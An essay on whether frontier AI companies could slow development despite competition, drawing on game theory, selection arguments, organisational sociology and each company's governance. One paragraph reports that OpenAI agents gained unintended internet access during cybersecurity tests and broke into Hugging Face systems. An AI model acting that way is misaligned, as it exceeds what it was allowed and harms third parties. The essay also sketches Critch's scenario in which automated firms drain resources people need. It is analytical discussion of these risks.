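# Choice and Competition at Frontier AI Companies: Could Their Executives and Engineers Slow Down?

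## What is being asked, and who decides at an AI company

A frontier AI company, or frontier lab, trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The leading American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. During 2026 the heads of several of them said publicly that the technology was advancing faster than the work of making it safe. They kept building it, and many of their senior staff said that slowing down alone would harm any company too much. Economists, sociologists and AI researchers disagree about whether competition leaves the companies no alternative.

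The broadest joint statement came on 28 July 2026, when more than 1,200 employees of these companies published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in capability, without a complete halt, so that safety work can keep up. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. They turned to government because each company is "under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally, according to a passage of the letter reprinted in the blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

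By September the language was stronger. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that the industry must improve its models more slowly. Evan Hubinger, a safety lead at Anthropic, wrote that he and his colleagues earnestly believe AI could kill all humans. In the same month, Anthropic's model Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's code, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. In The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, a former Microsoft executive objected, "It is their company. They could just stop." Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but denied that anything about the future of AI is inevitable and pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race.

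### Four meanings of "no choice"

Someone who says "we have no choice" about building AI may be making any of four claims:

- Slowing is impossible. Nobody at the company could bring it about.
- Slowing is possible but would ruin the company.
- Slowing would change nothing, because others would do the same work. This is the replacement argument.
- The pressure excuses those who go on, whatever else they could have done.

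Each of the four claims can be true while the other three are false. Suppose someone asks the owner of a fishing boat to stop fishing a lake where the fish are dying out. If he has leased out the boat for the season and has no right to recall it, he cannot stop it. But he has savings to live on, the fish would recover if the boat stopped because it is the only one on the lake, and he knew they were dying out when he signed the lease. If he instead owes money on the boat, he can stop and the fish will recover, but the bank will take the boat. Neighbours who also live off the lake need not accept his debts as an excuse. If he is rich and has nineteen competitors, he could stop easily and could not use hardship as an excuse, but the others would catch his share within the week. If a gang threatens to hurt his brother unless he keeps fishing, he could refuse and keep the boat, and the fish would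 recover, but hardly anyone would blame him for continuing to fish.

AI executives and their critics switch between these claims without saying so. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and in the same sentence promised that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that safe AI was impossible. These statements are consistent only if the first is about a worldwide halt and the second is about Anthropic alone, so he is not claiming that Anthropic is unable to stop. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly told employees that the company could not currently afford to lose ground to rivals, which is a claim about cost. That report comes from unnamed sources, by way of The Information and then Inc. Russia. The economist Christian Catalini made the replacement argument when he asked why China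 would wait if American labs paced themselves.

The claim that a company literally cannot slow down is the easiest of the four to test, and it is false, at least for short periods. In OpenAI's 30 November 2026 essay *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, recalled that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models that September to do safety and security work. They said the pause put OpenAI at a real competitive disadvantage. The serious disagreement is about how large that disadvantage becomes over a longer period, whether restraint by one company changes the outcome, and how far competitive pressure excuses anyone.

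### Structure, agency, incentive and discretion

Four terms help separate these disagreements. Structure means the conditions an actor faces and cannot change alone, such as rivals, investors, law and professional norms. Agency is the capacity to act differently under those conditions and thereby change the outcome. An incentive is a reward or penalty that makes an action more or less attractive without forcing or preventing it. Discretion is the range of actions a company's leaders can take without losing the company or their jobs.

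A chief executive can have agency without discretion. One might be able to cancel a training run and really change what gets built that year, but lose the job the next morning. An executive whose job is entirely secure has wide discretion to cancel the run, but little agency if a rival reaches the same capability a month later.

What counts as structure also depends on whose position one considers. An engineer at OpenAI has to work within a training schedule that Altman can decide to change. Similarly, each company has to take its rivals' speed as given, although that speed results largely from decisions by people at those rivals. An agreement among the companies, or a law, could change it. It is therefore consistent to say that Anthropic cannot alter the race on its own but that the industry can.

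### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

Reporters and researchers often describe the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, as in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The term comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. In the table below, companies A and B each choose whether to slow or to race. Each cell shows the value of the result to A, then to B, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

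| Prisoner's dilemma | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing. A does better by racing either way, and so does B, so both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both slowed.

The one difference in the assurance game is that each company prefers slowing down together to racing ahead while the other holds back, perhaps because its leaders think safer technology is worth more than a lead.

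| Assurance game | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A now does best by doing whatever B does. Joint slowing and joint racing are both stable, so A's choice depends on what it expects B to do. If A thinks B will slow with probability *p*, slowing is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*) to A on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Slowing is better when *p* is greater than one half. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, no value of *p* makes slowing the better choice.

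In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, an agreement needs penalties or some other change in the payoffs, because each company gains by breaking its promise even when it is certain that the other will keep its own. In an assurance game, reliable information about the other company may be enough. Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, and called this the key step for verifying any commitment to pace. This verification could by itself make an agreement hold in an assurance game, but in a one-off prisoner's dilemma it would only help to detect cheating.

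Public statements do not show which game the companies are in. Axios supports its label by observing that everyone may be safer if all labs slow together, while a lab that slows alone risks defeat, but both tables have those features. The games differ in what a company would do if it knew that its rivals had slowed, and nobody has yet observed that. Some companies may not have the preferences in either table. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told the New York Times that tight control of AI would mean "abandoning our values", as The Next Web reported. A leader who holds that view may prefer that all companies race rather than that all slow down, and then the companies would have no shared goal for an agreement to secure.

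### How the competition arose

The rivals that each company now cites as a constraint were formed over about thirteen years, and several of their founders knew one another.

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Their stated aim was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve other problems. Google bought the company in 2014.

Altman, Elon Musk, Brockman and others announced OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory that would develop AI for the benefit of humanity, without needing to earn a financial return. Rivalry with Google was part of the plan from the start. Altman had emailed Musk in May 2015 that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. The email became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

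Amodei and six colleagues left OpenAI over disagreements about safety and started Anthropic in February 2021, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025). Amodei has since said the reasoning was that a company that built AI carefully, published its safety methods and got others to copy them could make the total risk lower than if it did not exist. He concedes a tension in the plan, since a company has most influence over its rivals when it leads, but leading also speeds up the field.

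OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) marked the anniversary by describing Altman's reservations about the next four years. ChatGPT brought in a mass public, along with far more money and competition. Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, founded xAI in 2023.

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic both justified starting a new company partly by the danger of leaving AI to existing developers, and each new company added to the pressure on the rest. Their reasoning may still have been right, since nobody knows how fast Google would have moved alone. But people who now describe the competition as imposed on them helped create it.

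### Who can order a slowdown

At all five companies the chief executive can delay a project in the ordinary course of business. The companies differ in who can overrule or replace that person.

Anthropic has the most elaborate arrangement. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special share that elects four of the seven directors, and the seven co-founders jointly hold another that carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote. Public investors cannot outvote either share. Each founder has one vote on how to use the joint share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, and the majority decides, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Amodei therefore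 needs the support of three of the other six to decide how that share is voted. The trust can also remove the directors it elects. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, it cannot dismiss Amodei directly and would have to act through the board.

The trustees are meant to have no financial stake, and the trust's share carries no right to profits. Managers and overseers are less clearly separated elsewhere in the structure. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) notes that Anthropic used an exemption in Nasdaq's rules to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that handles board nominations. She is the sister of Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei. On the day of the listing, he promised to pace the training and deployment of AI systems for as long as safety required. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes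 him as saying, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." Outside shareholders, at least, do not have enough votes to force him to bend.

A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI's commercial company. Its directors could order a slowdown or replace Altman, as the nonprofit's earlier board briefly did in November 2023. The memorandum that OpenAI signed with California's attorney general in October 2025 also lets the Foundation's safety and security committee halt the release of a model. But nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a page by critics of the company. One of the other two, the safety researcher Paul Christiano, joined in September 2026. A slowdown that lowered OpenAI's value would also shrink the Foundation's endowment. Its interest in the company was worth about $167 billion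 at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, so Hassabis answers to Alphabet's chief executive and board. They in turn answer to Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who have long held a majority of the votes together through shares that carry ten votes each. Zuckerberg controls Meta through shares of the same kind, and he is also its chief executive and chairman. In July, Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the pacing letter on the same day that Zuckerberg attacked rival labs for talk "overwhelmingly filled with doom". Zhao can argue for a slower pace at Meta, but Zuckerberg can refuse it, and no shareholder can overrule him.

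xAI now belongs to Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, whose own share sale in June 2026 concentrated power with him, as The Straits Times reported. When Amodei published his September essay, Musk wrote "Dario is right". He has the authority to act on that opinion at xAI without persuading anyone else.

### The decisions at issue

"Slowing down" can mean several different actions, and different people control them. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) lists delaying a large training run, holding back a release, limiting access to dangerous capabilities, and requiring stronger security or more outside evaluation before development continues.

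Senior executives decide whether to start a training run, because it ties up scarce computing power and a great deal of money. That decision determines whether a new capability will exist at all. Whether to use the finished model inside the company is a separate decision, which outsiders can rarely see. It matters more as models take over research work. Anthropic told investors that each new version of Claude "directly accelerates development of the next", so a company could withhold every model from the public and still be speeding up its own development.

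Using AI systems inside a company can also be dangerous. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, had gained unintended internet access during cybersecurity tests and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Holding back a public release would not have prevented this, because it happened during testing. As Sharma notes, the evaluation had fewer safeguards than OpenAI applies to its products.

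Releasing a model is the decision that brings in revenue, and customers and rivals notice it at once. Withholding a release is the easiest kind of restraint for a competitor to verify, because checking a promise about training or internal use requires someone with access to the company.

Executives can settle later decisions in advance by signing contracts. By the time of its listing, Anthropic had committed to about $895.4 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months, according to The Tech Portal. Executives who sign such agreements keep the formal power to slow down, but make slowing down more expensive. If they later cite financial pressure as a reason not to slow down, they will have created part of it themselves.

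Taking or leaving a job is the only decision on the list that an engineer makes alone. Jacob Coxon, a scientist at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and warned that the company and its competitors were racing to build systems they "may not be able to control". Whether his resignation slowed development depends on how hard he was to replace and how the people who stayed responded.

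## The view that competition leaves no choice

People who hold the structural view expect a frontier AI company to behave in much the same way whoever runs it. They think competition decides which companies stay at the frontier, and that a company whose leaders act on their fears about AI will fall behind companies whose leaders do not. They can hold this view without thinking that executives are greedy or that their warnings are insincere. Economists developed its core, the selection argument, between 1950 and 1962 while thinking about ordinary firms.

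### Selection without intention

Textbook economists assumed that firms maximise profit. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, objected that nobody can do this when the future is uncertain. Each plan a manager might choose has a range of possible results, and the ranges overlap. One plan may offer a higher average profit and another a smaller risk of a heavy loss, so it makes no sense to ask which is the maximum. Alchian therefore set motives aside and asked which firms would survive competition.

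He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. After a while, everyone still moving is on that road. They are there by luck, though an observer might credit them with foresight. If someone moves the petrol to another road, some of the stranded travellers can set off again, and the pattern of traffic changes even though no traveller has switched roads.

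In a market, firms survive only if they cover their costs, whatever their owners intended. Suppose wages rise and every businessman tells a researcher that he has not cut his workforce. Firms that happen to use less labour still have lower costs and are more likely to survive, so the average firm ends up using less labour even if all the businessmen told the truth. By the same reasoning, an economist could believe every AI executive's promise of caution and still expect the surviving companies to be the fast ones.

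Milton Friedman used this mechanism in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953) to defend the assumption that Alchian had dropped. He gave the example of an expert billiard player, who shoots as if he had solved the equations of motion because otherwise he would not be an expert. Friedman argued that firms likewise behave as if they maximised their returns, because a firm that doesn't loses resources and can then survive only on outside money. Investors have given AI companies a great deal of such money, so selection among them depends partly on what investors believe.

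Alchian's claim was weaker than Friedman's. He argued that a firm needs positive profits, which may be far below the highest possible, and that it earns them by being better than its actual competitors. As in a race, he wrote, "the award goes to the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf". The selection argument therefore implies that AI companies have a reason to keep up with one another, but not that they all have to move at any particular speed.

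### Becker's random shoppers

Gary Becker went further in *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory* (1962). He asked how much of the standard theory of markets would remain if people chose at random. Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer (2013), in *The economic consequences of homo economicus*, set out his reasoning with a diagram, but a small example works as well:

1. Each of many shoppers has $100 to spend on bread and wine, which cost $1 a unit. A shopper can buy 100 units of bread, 100 of wine, or any mixture that adds up to 100.
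2. Every shopper picks a mixture at random. Nobody can predict what one shopper will buy, but the average over a large crowd is 50 units of each. Peck (2006) gives the general formula: average purchases of a good equal the average share of income that goes on it, times income, divided by the price. With all mixtures equally likely, the share is one half.
3. The price of wine doubles to $2. The rise also makes the shoppers poorer, and Becker wanted to isolate the effect of the price. He therefore gave them enough extra money to afford the old average basket, which now costs $150.
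4. The shoppers pick at random again. They spend $75 on each good on average, which buys 75 units of bread and 37.5 of wine.

Wine purchases have fallen by a quarter. Rational shoppers would also buy less, according to the textbooks, but nobody here paid attention to the price. The average purchase changed because the range of affordable mixtures changed.

Becker got a similar result from shoppers who stick to their habits. Someone who used to buy 80 units of wine and 20 of bread would now need $180 to do the same. Even if he gives up bread, his $150 buys only 75 units of wine. Someone who used to buy 20 units of wine and 80 of bread needs $120 and can carry on as before. Total wine purchases fall because the price rise forces the heaviest buyers to cut back.

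Becker concluded, "Households may be irrational and yet markets quite rational". *Gary Becker, RIP* (Sundstrom, 2014) quotes this line with a warning. Becker had shown that demand falls when prices rise, but not that the outcome is good for anyone, and economists' usual proof that markets are efficient requires people to choose rationally. Similarly, even if competition fully explained how fast AI companies move, that would not show that the speed is desirable.

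Becker treated producers more loosely. They cannot make losses for ever, so when prices fall, fewer ways of producing remain viable, whatever the managers want. In *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2018) argues that if the explanation is budgets and bankruptcy, it rests on institutions, and a society with different institutions would have a different economics. He thinks this conclusion would have horrified Becker. Moscati and Tubaro, in *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory*, judge Friedman's "as if" defence weak in the light of Becker's model. When random and rational shoppers produce the same pattern, an observer cannot tell from the pattern which kind produced it. Similarly, if greedy, frightened and idealistic executives would all build AI at the same speed, an observer cannot infer their motives from that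 speed.

The economist Israel Kirzner objected that Becker took prices as given and never explained how shoppers who ignore prices could bring them about. A structural account of AI that takes the speed of the race as given has the same gap. Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer answer Kirzner with a 1993 experiment in which Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder let computer programs trade by making random offers. The programs had to stay within a budget, and after a few rounds their prices came close to those economists predict for rational traders. So a market's rules can sometimes produce both the prices and the response to them, without anyone intending either.

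### Situations with one exit

Becker's shoppers still have a wide choice, since each can buy anything from no wine to 75 units. A company would have no choice at all only under a much tighter constraint.

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that social scientists can often explain what people do from the "logic of the situation", with very little psychology, as Langlois (1998) recounts in *Rule-following, expertise, and rationality*. Spiro Latsis's *Situational Determinism in Economics* (1972) identified the extreme case, a single-exit situation, in which only one course of action lets the firm survive. When a theatre with one door is on fire, everyone who wants to live heads for that door, whether they are brave or selfish.

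Perfect competition is the standard economic example. Suppose thousands of sellers offer the same product at $10 and the cheapest way to make it also costs $10. A seller who spends another 50 cents per unit on safety loses 50 cents on each sale. He cannot raise his price, because his customers would go elsewhere, so he must drop the safety measure or close. A firm that can charge $14 for something that costs it $10 can spend up to $4 per unit on safety without making a loss. Predicting what this firm will do requires knowing who runs it and what they care about. Latsis complained that economists went on writing about firms of the second kind as though they had only one viable option. In *Situational determinism revisited*, Nightingale (1994) thinks that Latsis's distinction between the two kinds of firms effectively exposed economists' wish for fully deterministic models, but that critics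 rightly faulted his case for an alternative.

Debra Satz and John Ferejohn reached a similar conclusion in *Rational Choice and Social Theory* (1994). They argued that rational choice explanations work best where the environment leaves people the least room to choose. Economists are better at explaining firms in competitive markets than consumers, because a firm that ignores profit goes bankrupt, while a shopper who chooses badly faces no comparable penalty. Political scientists likewise explain parties better than voters, because a party that ignores votes loses power. In both successful cases the interest comes from the position, and anyone who holds that position has to pursue the interest or give way to someone who will.

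The test of the structural view is therefore how tightly competition constrains AI companies. The tighter the constraint, the less it matters who leads them. But both outsiders and executives can misjudge how tight it is. Langlois stresses that a description of someone's situation is always a reconstruction, and that people may not understand the kind of problem they face. People also look for ways around their constraints. When the United States imposed a national speed limit of 55 miles an hour in the 1970s, some drivers slowed down and others bought radar detectors and CB radios. An executive who says there is only one option may be right, or may not have looked for others.

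### Traps that nobody chose

The best-known version of the structural view outside economics is the blogger Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). In one of its examples, a thousand fish farms share a lake. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so without filters nobody earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month, so if all the farmers run filters, each earns $700. If one farmer then switches his off, he saves $300 and loses $1 to his own waste, so he earns $999 while the others earn $699. The others eventually switch theirs off too, and the lake becomes as dirty as before.

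Alexander argued from such cases that whenever competitors can gain an advantage by sacrificing something they all value, some will do so and the rest must copy them or drop out. In the end nobody is ahead, and everyone has lost what they valued. He thought that spare resources, physical limits and coordination had so far kept this process from destroying everything people value, and he feared that new technology would weaken those protections. The point about spare resources is also Latsis's, since a farmer with money to spare can afford to keep the filter on.

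The AI researcher Andrew Critch applied similar reasoning to companies that use AI in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes* (2021). He calls a process robust if it continues when someone tries to disturb it, and agent-agnostic if it does not much matter who carries out each part. In one of his scenarios, companies hand their management to AI systems because doing so makes them faster. The automated companies trade mostly with one another and gradually use up resources that people need to live. A company whose board refused to automate would lose business to the others, and the process would continue. Critch concluded that researchers should study such processes as well as the AI systems within them, because making each system obey its own company would not by itself prevent the scenario.

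Most discussions divide harm from AI into accidents and misuse. In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argued that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, such as a faulty system or a malicious user. They added a third category, structural risk, which covers how AI changes people's incentives and how existing incentives shape people's use of AI. They suggested that after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope had become so steep than what set the snow moving.

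In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) describe races between developers as making every other risk more likely and more severe. But they separately list corporate indifference, where companies accept known risks when profits are at stake. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a company takes a risk because it is indifferent or because competition forces it to, and only in the second case can the company truthfully say that it has no alternative.

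For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025, seeing one another's reasons between rounds. Competition between developers or states tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5. The experts put the chance that it would lead to a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths, within five years at 16.6% if nobody took new precautions, and at no more than 10% with practical precautions. They also gave AI developers, governments and other regulators the most responsibility for dealing with AI risks, and the survey's definition of responsibility included being able to act. These are opinions, but they suggest that people can take competition very seriously without thinking that it leaves developers helpless.

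### Who says that a company cannot slow alone

Few people inside the companies have said explicitly that it is impossible to slow down alone. Even the signatories of the pacing letter wrote only of competitive pressure. In September 2026, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported that AI executives and researchers increasingly believe they cannot safely slow the race on their own. That is the reporters' summary, and the people they quote make several different claims.

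Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. He was describing what labs ought to do, and did not say they were unable to do it. Coxon, the scientist who resigned from Anthropic, wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither company is acting responsibly". That accusation makes little sense unless the companies could behave better. Hubinger agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He also said Anthropic was doing its best, although it had no plan yet for aligning AI far more capable than people.

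US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent stated this view bluntly: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He was talking about the United States as a whole, but an American company that slowed down would also face competition from American rivals.

Insiders know more than anyone about the pressure they are under, but they have an interest in describing it as irresistible. Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, told his followers that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing in public while their lobbyists work for the opposite. Axios adds that the people giving the warnings have the strongest incentives to keep the race going. Insiders' statements are better evidence of how the race looks to them than of whether a company would survive slowing down.

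### What sociologists add

The economists use "structure" to mean mainly prices, profits and rivals. Sociologists who study organisations also include routines, professional norms and dependence on outsiders. These can keep a company on course even when no rival is about to overtake it.

In *The Population Ecology of Organizations* (1977), Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued that organisations seldom change their basic character. They have sunk money into equipment and staff, some of their people would lose from a change, and laws and outside expectations limit what they can change. An industry therefore changes mostly because new organisations replace failed ones. In *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984), Hannan and Freeman added that selection favours inertia. Customers and investors prefer organisations that perform reliably and can account for what they did. Reliability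 and accountability require stable routines, which are hard to alter. They also argued that an organisation that rebuilds its core faces some of the dangers of a newly founded one.

By this reasoning, a company that has built its staff, contracts and reputation around training ever more capable models would struggle to do anything else, even if its chief executive wanted to. Anthropic's long-term purchase commitments also make it harder to change course. But inertia would preserve cautious routines just as well if the founders had established them at the start.

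Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked why organisations in the same field become so alike, even where the likeness does not make them more efficient. *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983) describes three routes:

- **Coercive:** governments, or others on whom the organisations depend, impose the same requirements on all of them. Several American states have considered making outside audits compulsory for AI developers, which would have this effect. Axios reports that Bores criticised OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat such proposals.
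- **Mimetic:** managers who do not know what will work copy whoever seems successful. Within four months of ChatGPT's launch, Google and Anthropic had both opened chatbots of their own to outside users.
- **Normative:** people with the same training, who read the same research and move between the same employers, bring a shared idea of good work with them. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. The pacing letter shows that shared norms can also favour restraint, since employees of rival companies signed the same text.

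Alchian thought that firms copy visible success because they cannot calculate the best action, and that copying also spares managers the blame they would face if a decision of their own went wrong. An AI executive who matches a rival's release may therefore be doing what is safest for his reputation, whether or not the company must match it to survive.

In *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik argued that outsiders gain power over an organisation by supplying resources it needs. That power grows with the importance of the resource, the supplier's freedom to decide who gets it, and the lack of other suppliers. Frontier companies need chips, electricity, data centres and capital. Anthropic's founders do not have to fear a shareholder vote, but the company still has to pay for the computing power it has ordered. Customers, lenders and investors can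 refuse to provide that money, which limits how long the company could hold back a product. Pfeffer and Salancik saw managers as constrained, but they also described how managers reduce their dependence on outsiders, for example by merging with suppliers, signing long contracts or lobbying for different laws.

In all these accounts, managers might at least notice the pressure, but Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) describes a case in which people hardly did. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board, after rubber seals failed in one of its booster rockets. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching in such cold weather. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it. Many people concluded that managers under pressure to keep to the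 schedule had knowingly risked the astronauts' lives.

Vaughan began with much the same suspicion, but from the records she concluded that the managers had followed the rules. Engineers had found damage from hot gas on some of the seals since 1981. Each time, they analysed the damage, judged the risk acceptable and came to regard that amount of damage as normal, which made the next case seem less alarming. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. The evening before the launch, the engineers were worried about the cold but could not support their concern with the kind of data NASA's culture demanded. The managers who overruled them believed they were doing their jobs properly. In her account, pressure on budgets and schedules mattered mainly because, over the years, it had shaped what everyone regarded as normal work.

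NASA could have waited, as it had already postponed the same flight several times. But a structure that its own staff had built up over years made the launch look like the ordinary thing to do. An AI company could drift in the same way if its staff came to treat each safety incident as expected and carried on. To find out whether a company has drifted like this, a researcher would need its internal records of how staff judged earlier incidents.

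### Time, numbers and margins

The economist Sidney Winter raised the main objection to Friedman in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964). Selection can favour a way of doing business only if firms stick to it, and a firm that made money by accident last year may operate differently this year. Selection also requires profitable firms to use their profits to grow, and it fails if new firms with worse methods keep entering the market. Where competition is weak, inefficient firms can survive for a long time.

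Small advantages also take a long time to matter. If one firm grows by 10% a year and another of the same size grows by 9%, the first will take about 76 years to become twice as large as the second. If they grow by 100% and 50%, it will take less than two and a half years. The selection argument therefore gives a strong reason to expect racing only if restraint greatly reduces a company's growth. Whether it does at the leading AI companies depends on their profit margins and funding.

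The survival of companies that raced also doesn't show that racing was necessary. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the person who lost the first toss has drawn level. After ten years, about a hundred pairs will still be playing, by luck alone. Today's leading AI companies moved fast, but this is weak evidence that speed kept them alive unless one also knows how many fast companies failed.

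Even where selection works well, it explains only the average firm. Alchian wrote that his method predicts how the characteristics of the whole set of firms will change, but not that any particular firm will change. This limit matters more when there are only a few firms, as Becker's shoppers illustrate. A large crowd of shoppers will almost certainly buy less wine when the price doubles, but five of them, choosing at random before and after, will buy more about one time in five. There are about five leading American AI companies, so one unusual leader could visibly change the average.

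Defenders of the structural view have two good replies. First, companies can become alike long before any of them fails, because executives copy one another and boards can replace a chief executive in a day. Second, Critch's argument works without predicting what any one company will do, as long as another company takes over the work when one stops. That requires a rival close enough behind to do it.

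## The view that people choose and could choose otherwise

People who hold the agency view agree that AI companies compete hard, but deny that this leaves executives and engineers without alternatives. They add that much of the pressure consists of other people's decisions. Some of their opponents are determinists. Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate the whole economy, published an essay called "The future of AI is already written". According to *human agency at stake*, the essay argues that people discover technologies rather than forge them, and that nobody controls the path technology takes. The entrepreneur Luke Drago replied in *Technocalvinism* that people can still advance some technologies ahead of others.

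In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022), co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, responded to a milder fatalism she had met among people who feared AI. They had spent some fifteen years trying to design a perfectly safe superhuman AI, but dismissed slowing AI down as too ambitious. Grace thought the first guess about whether to try slowing it down should be "probably".

### Technologies that nobody builds

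Grace rejected the idea that technology follows a fixed path and that trying to avoid any part of it is futile. People never build most of the things they could, often because those things would be worthless. She included among them AI that would very probably kill its makers. Someone might build it by mistake, but no deep economic force drives people to build it. This argument works only if the makers know about the danger. Grace allowed that they might not, or that they might care more about a scientific triumph than about later harm.

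She also listed valuable technologies that people have slowed down out of caution. From the 1970s to the 2000s, the US drug regulator banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. People can be slow to develop something valuable even when nobody opposes it. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Grace concluded that economic forces are weaker than people think. Penicillin is weaker evidence for this than the vaccine, because few people in 1930 knew its value, whereas every large investor today has heard what AI might be worth.

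Grace also complained that people treat any pressure above zero as unlimited. They call a rule worthless if it would not stop every dangerous project, and they don't count a delay as a delay unless it could last forever. Grace saw a similar mistake in the assumption that coordination always requires a world treaty. Without any treaty, hardly anyone eats sand, because few people want to, or wears Victorian clothes, because it would look odd. If building powerful AI is bad for whoever builds it, accurate information might be enough to stop most people.

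She guessed that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI labs would produce a decent slowdown, and admitted she had little evidence. Events in 2026 count partly against this guess. Several of those leaders now say they are convinced, and OpenAI has paused some of its work, but all of the leaders have kept building. Perhaps they are convinced that AI is dangerous but doubt that their rivals would stop.

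### Races in which the winner may die

Many people compare AI development to an arms race, and Grace tested the comparison with three games. Players A and B each have ten units of wealth and decide whether to build, which costs one unit. In the arms race, a player who builds alone takes everything the other has. In the "suicide race", if either player builds, both lose all their wealth. In the mixed game, building destroys both players' wealth half the time, and the arms race rules apply the other half. The table shows A's average gain or loss.

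| | Arms race | Suicide race | Mixed game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A builds | 9 | −11 | −1 |
| Only B builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both build | −1 | −11 | −6 |

The arms race is a prisoner's dilemma because A does better by building, whether or not B builds. In the suicide race, A never gains by building. In the mixed game, A does best by copying B, as in an assurance game.

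The same calculation works for any chance of destruction *p*. Building alone is worth 9 − 20*p* to A, compared with 0 if neither builds. If B is building, joining in is worth −1 − 10*p* to A, compared with −10 for staying out. With these numbers, the players are in a prisoner's dilemma when *p* is below 45% and in an assurance game when it is between 45% and 90%, and neither should build when it is above 90%.

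Grace stressed that she had invented the numbers, and that extinction is more than ten times as bad as the cost of building. Suppose extinction is a loss of 100 units for A, while losing the race is still a loss of ten. The lower boundary then falls to about 8%. The upper boundary stays at 90%, because once B builds, the danger exists whether or not A builds too. An executive who puts the risk at 10% would gladly stop if rivals stopped, but would continue if they did not. Many of the executives' statements in 2026 fit this position.

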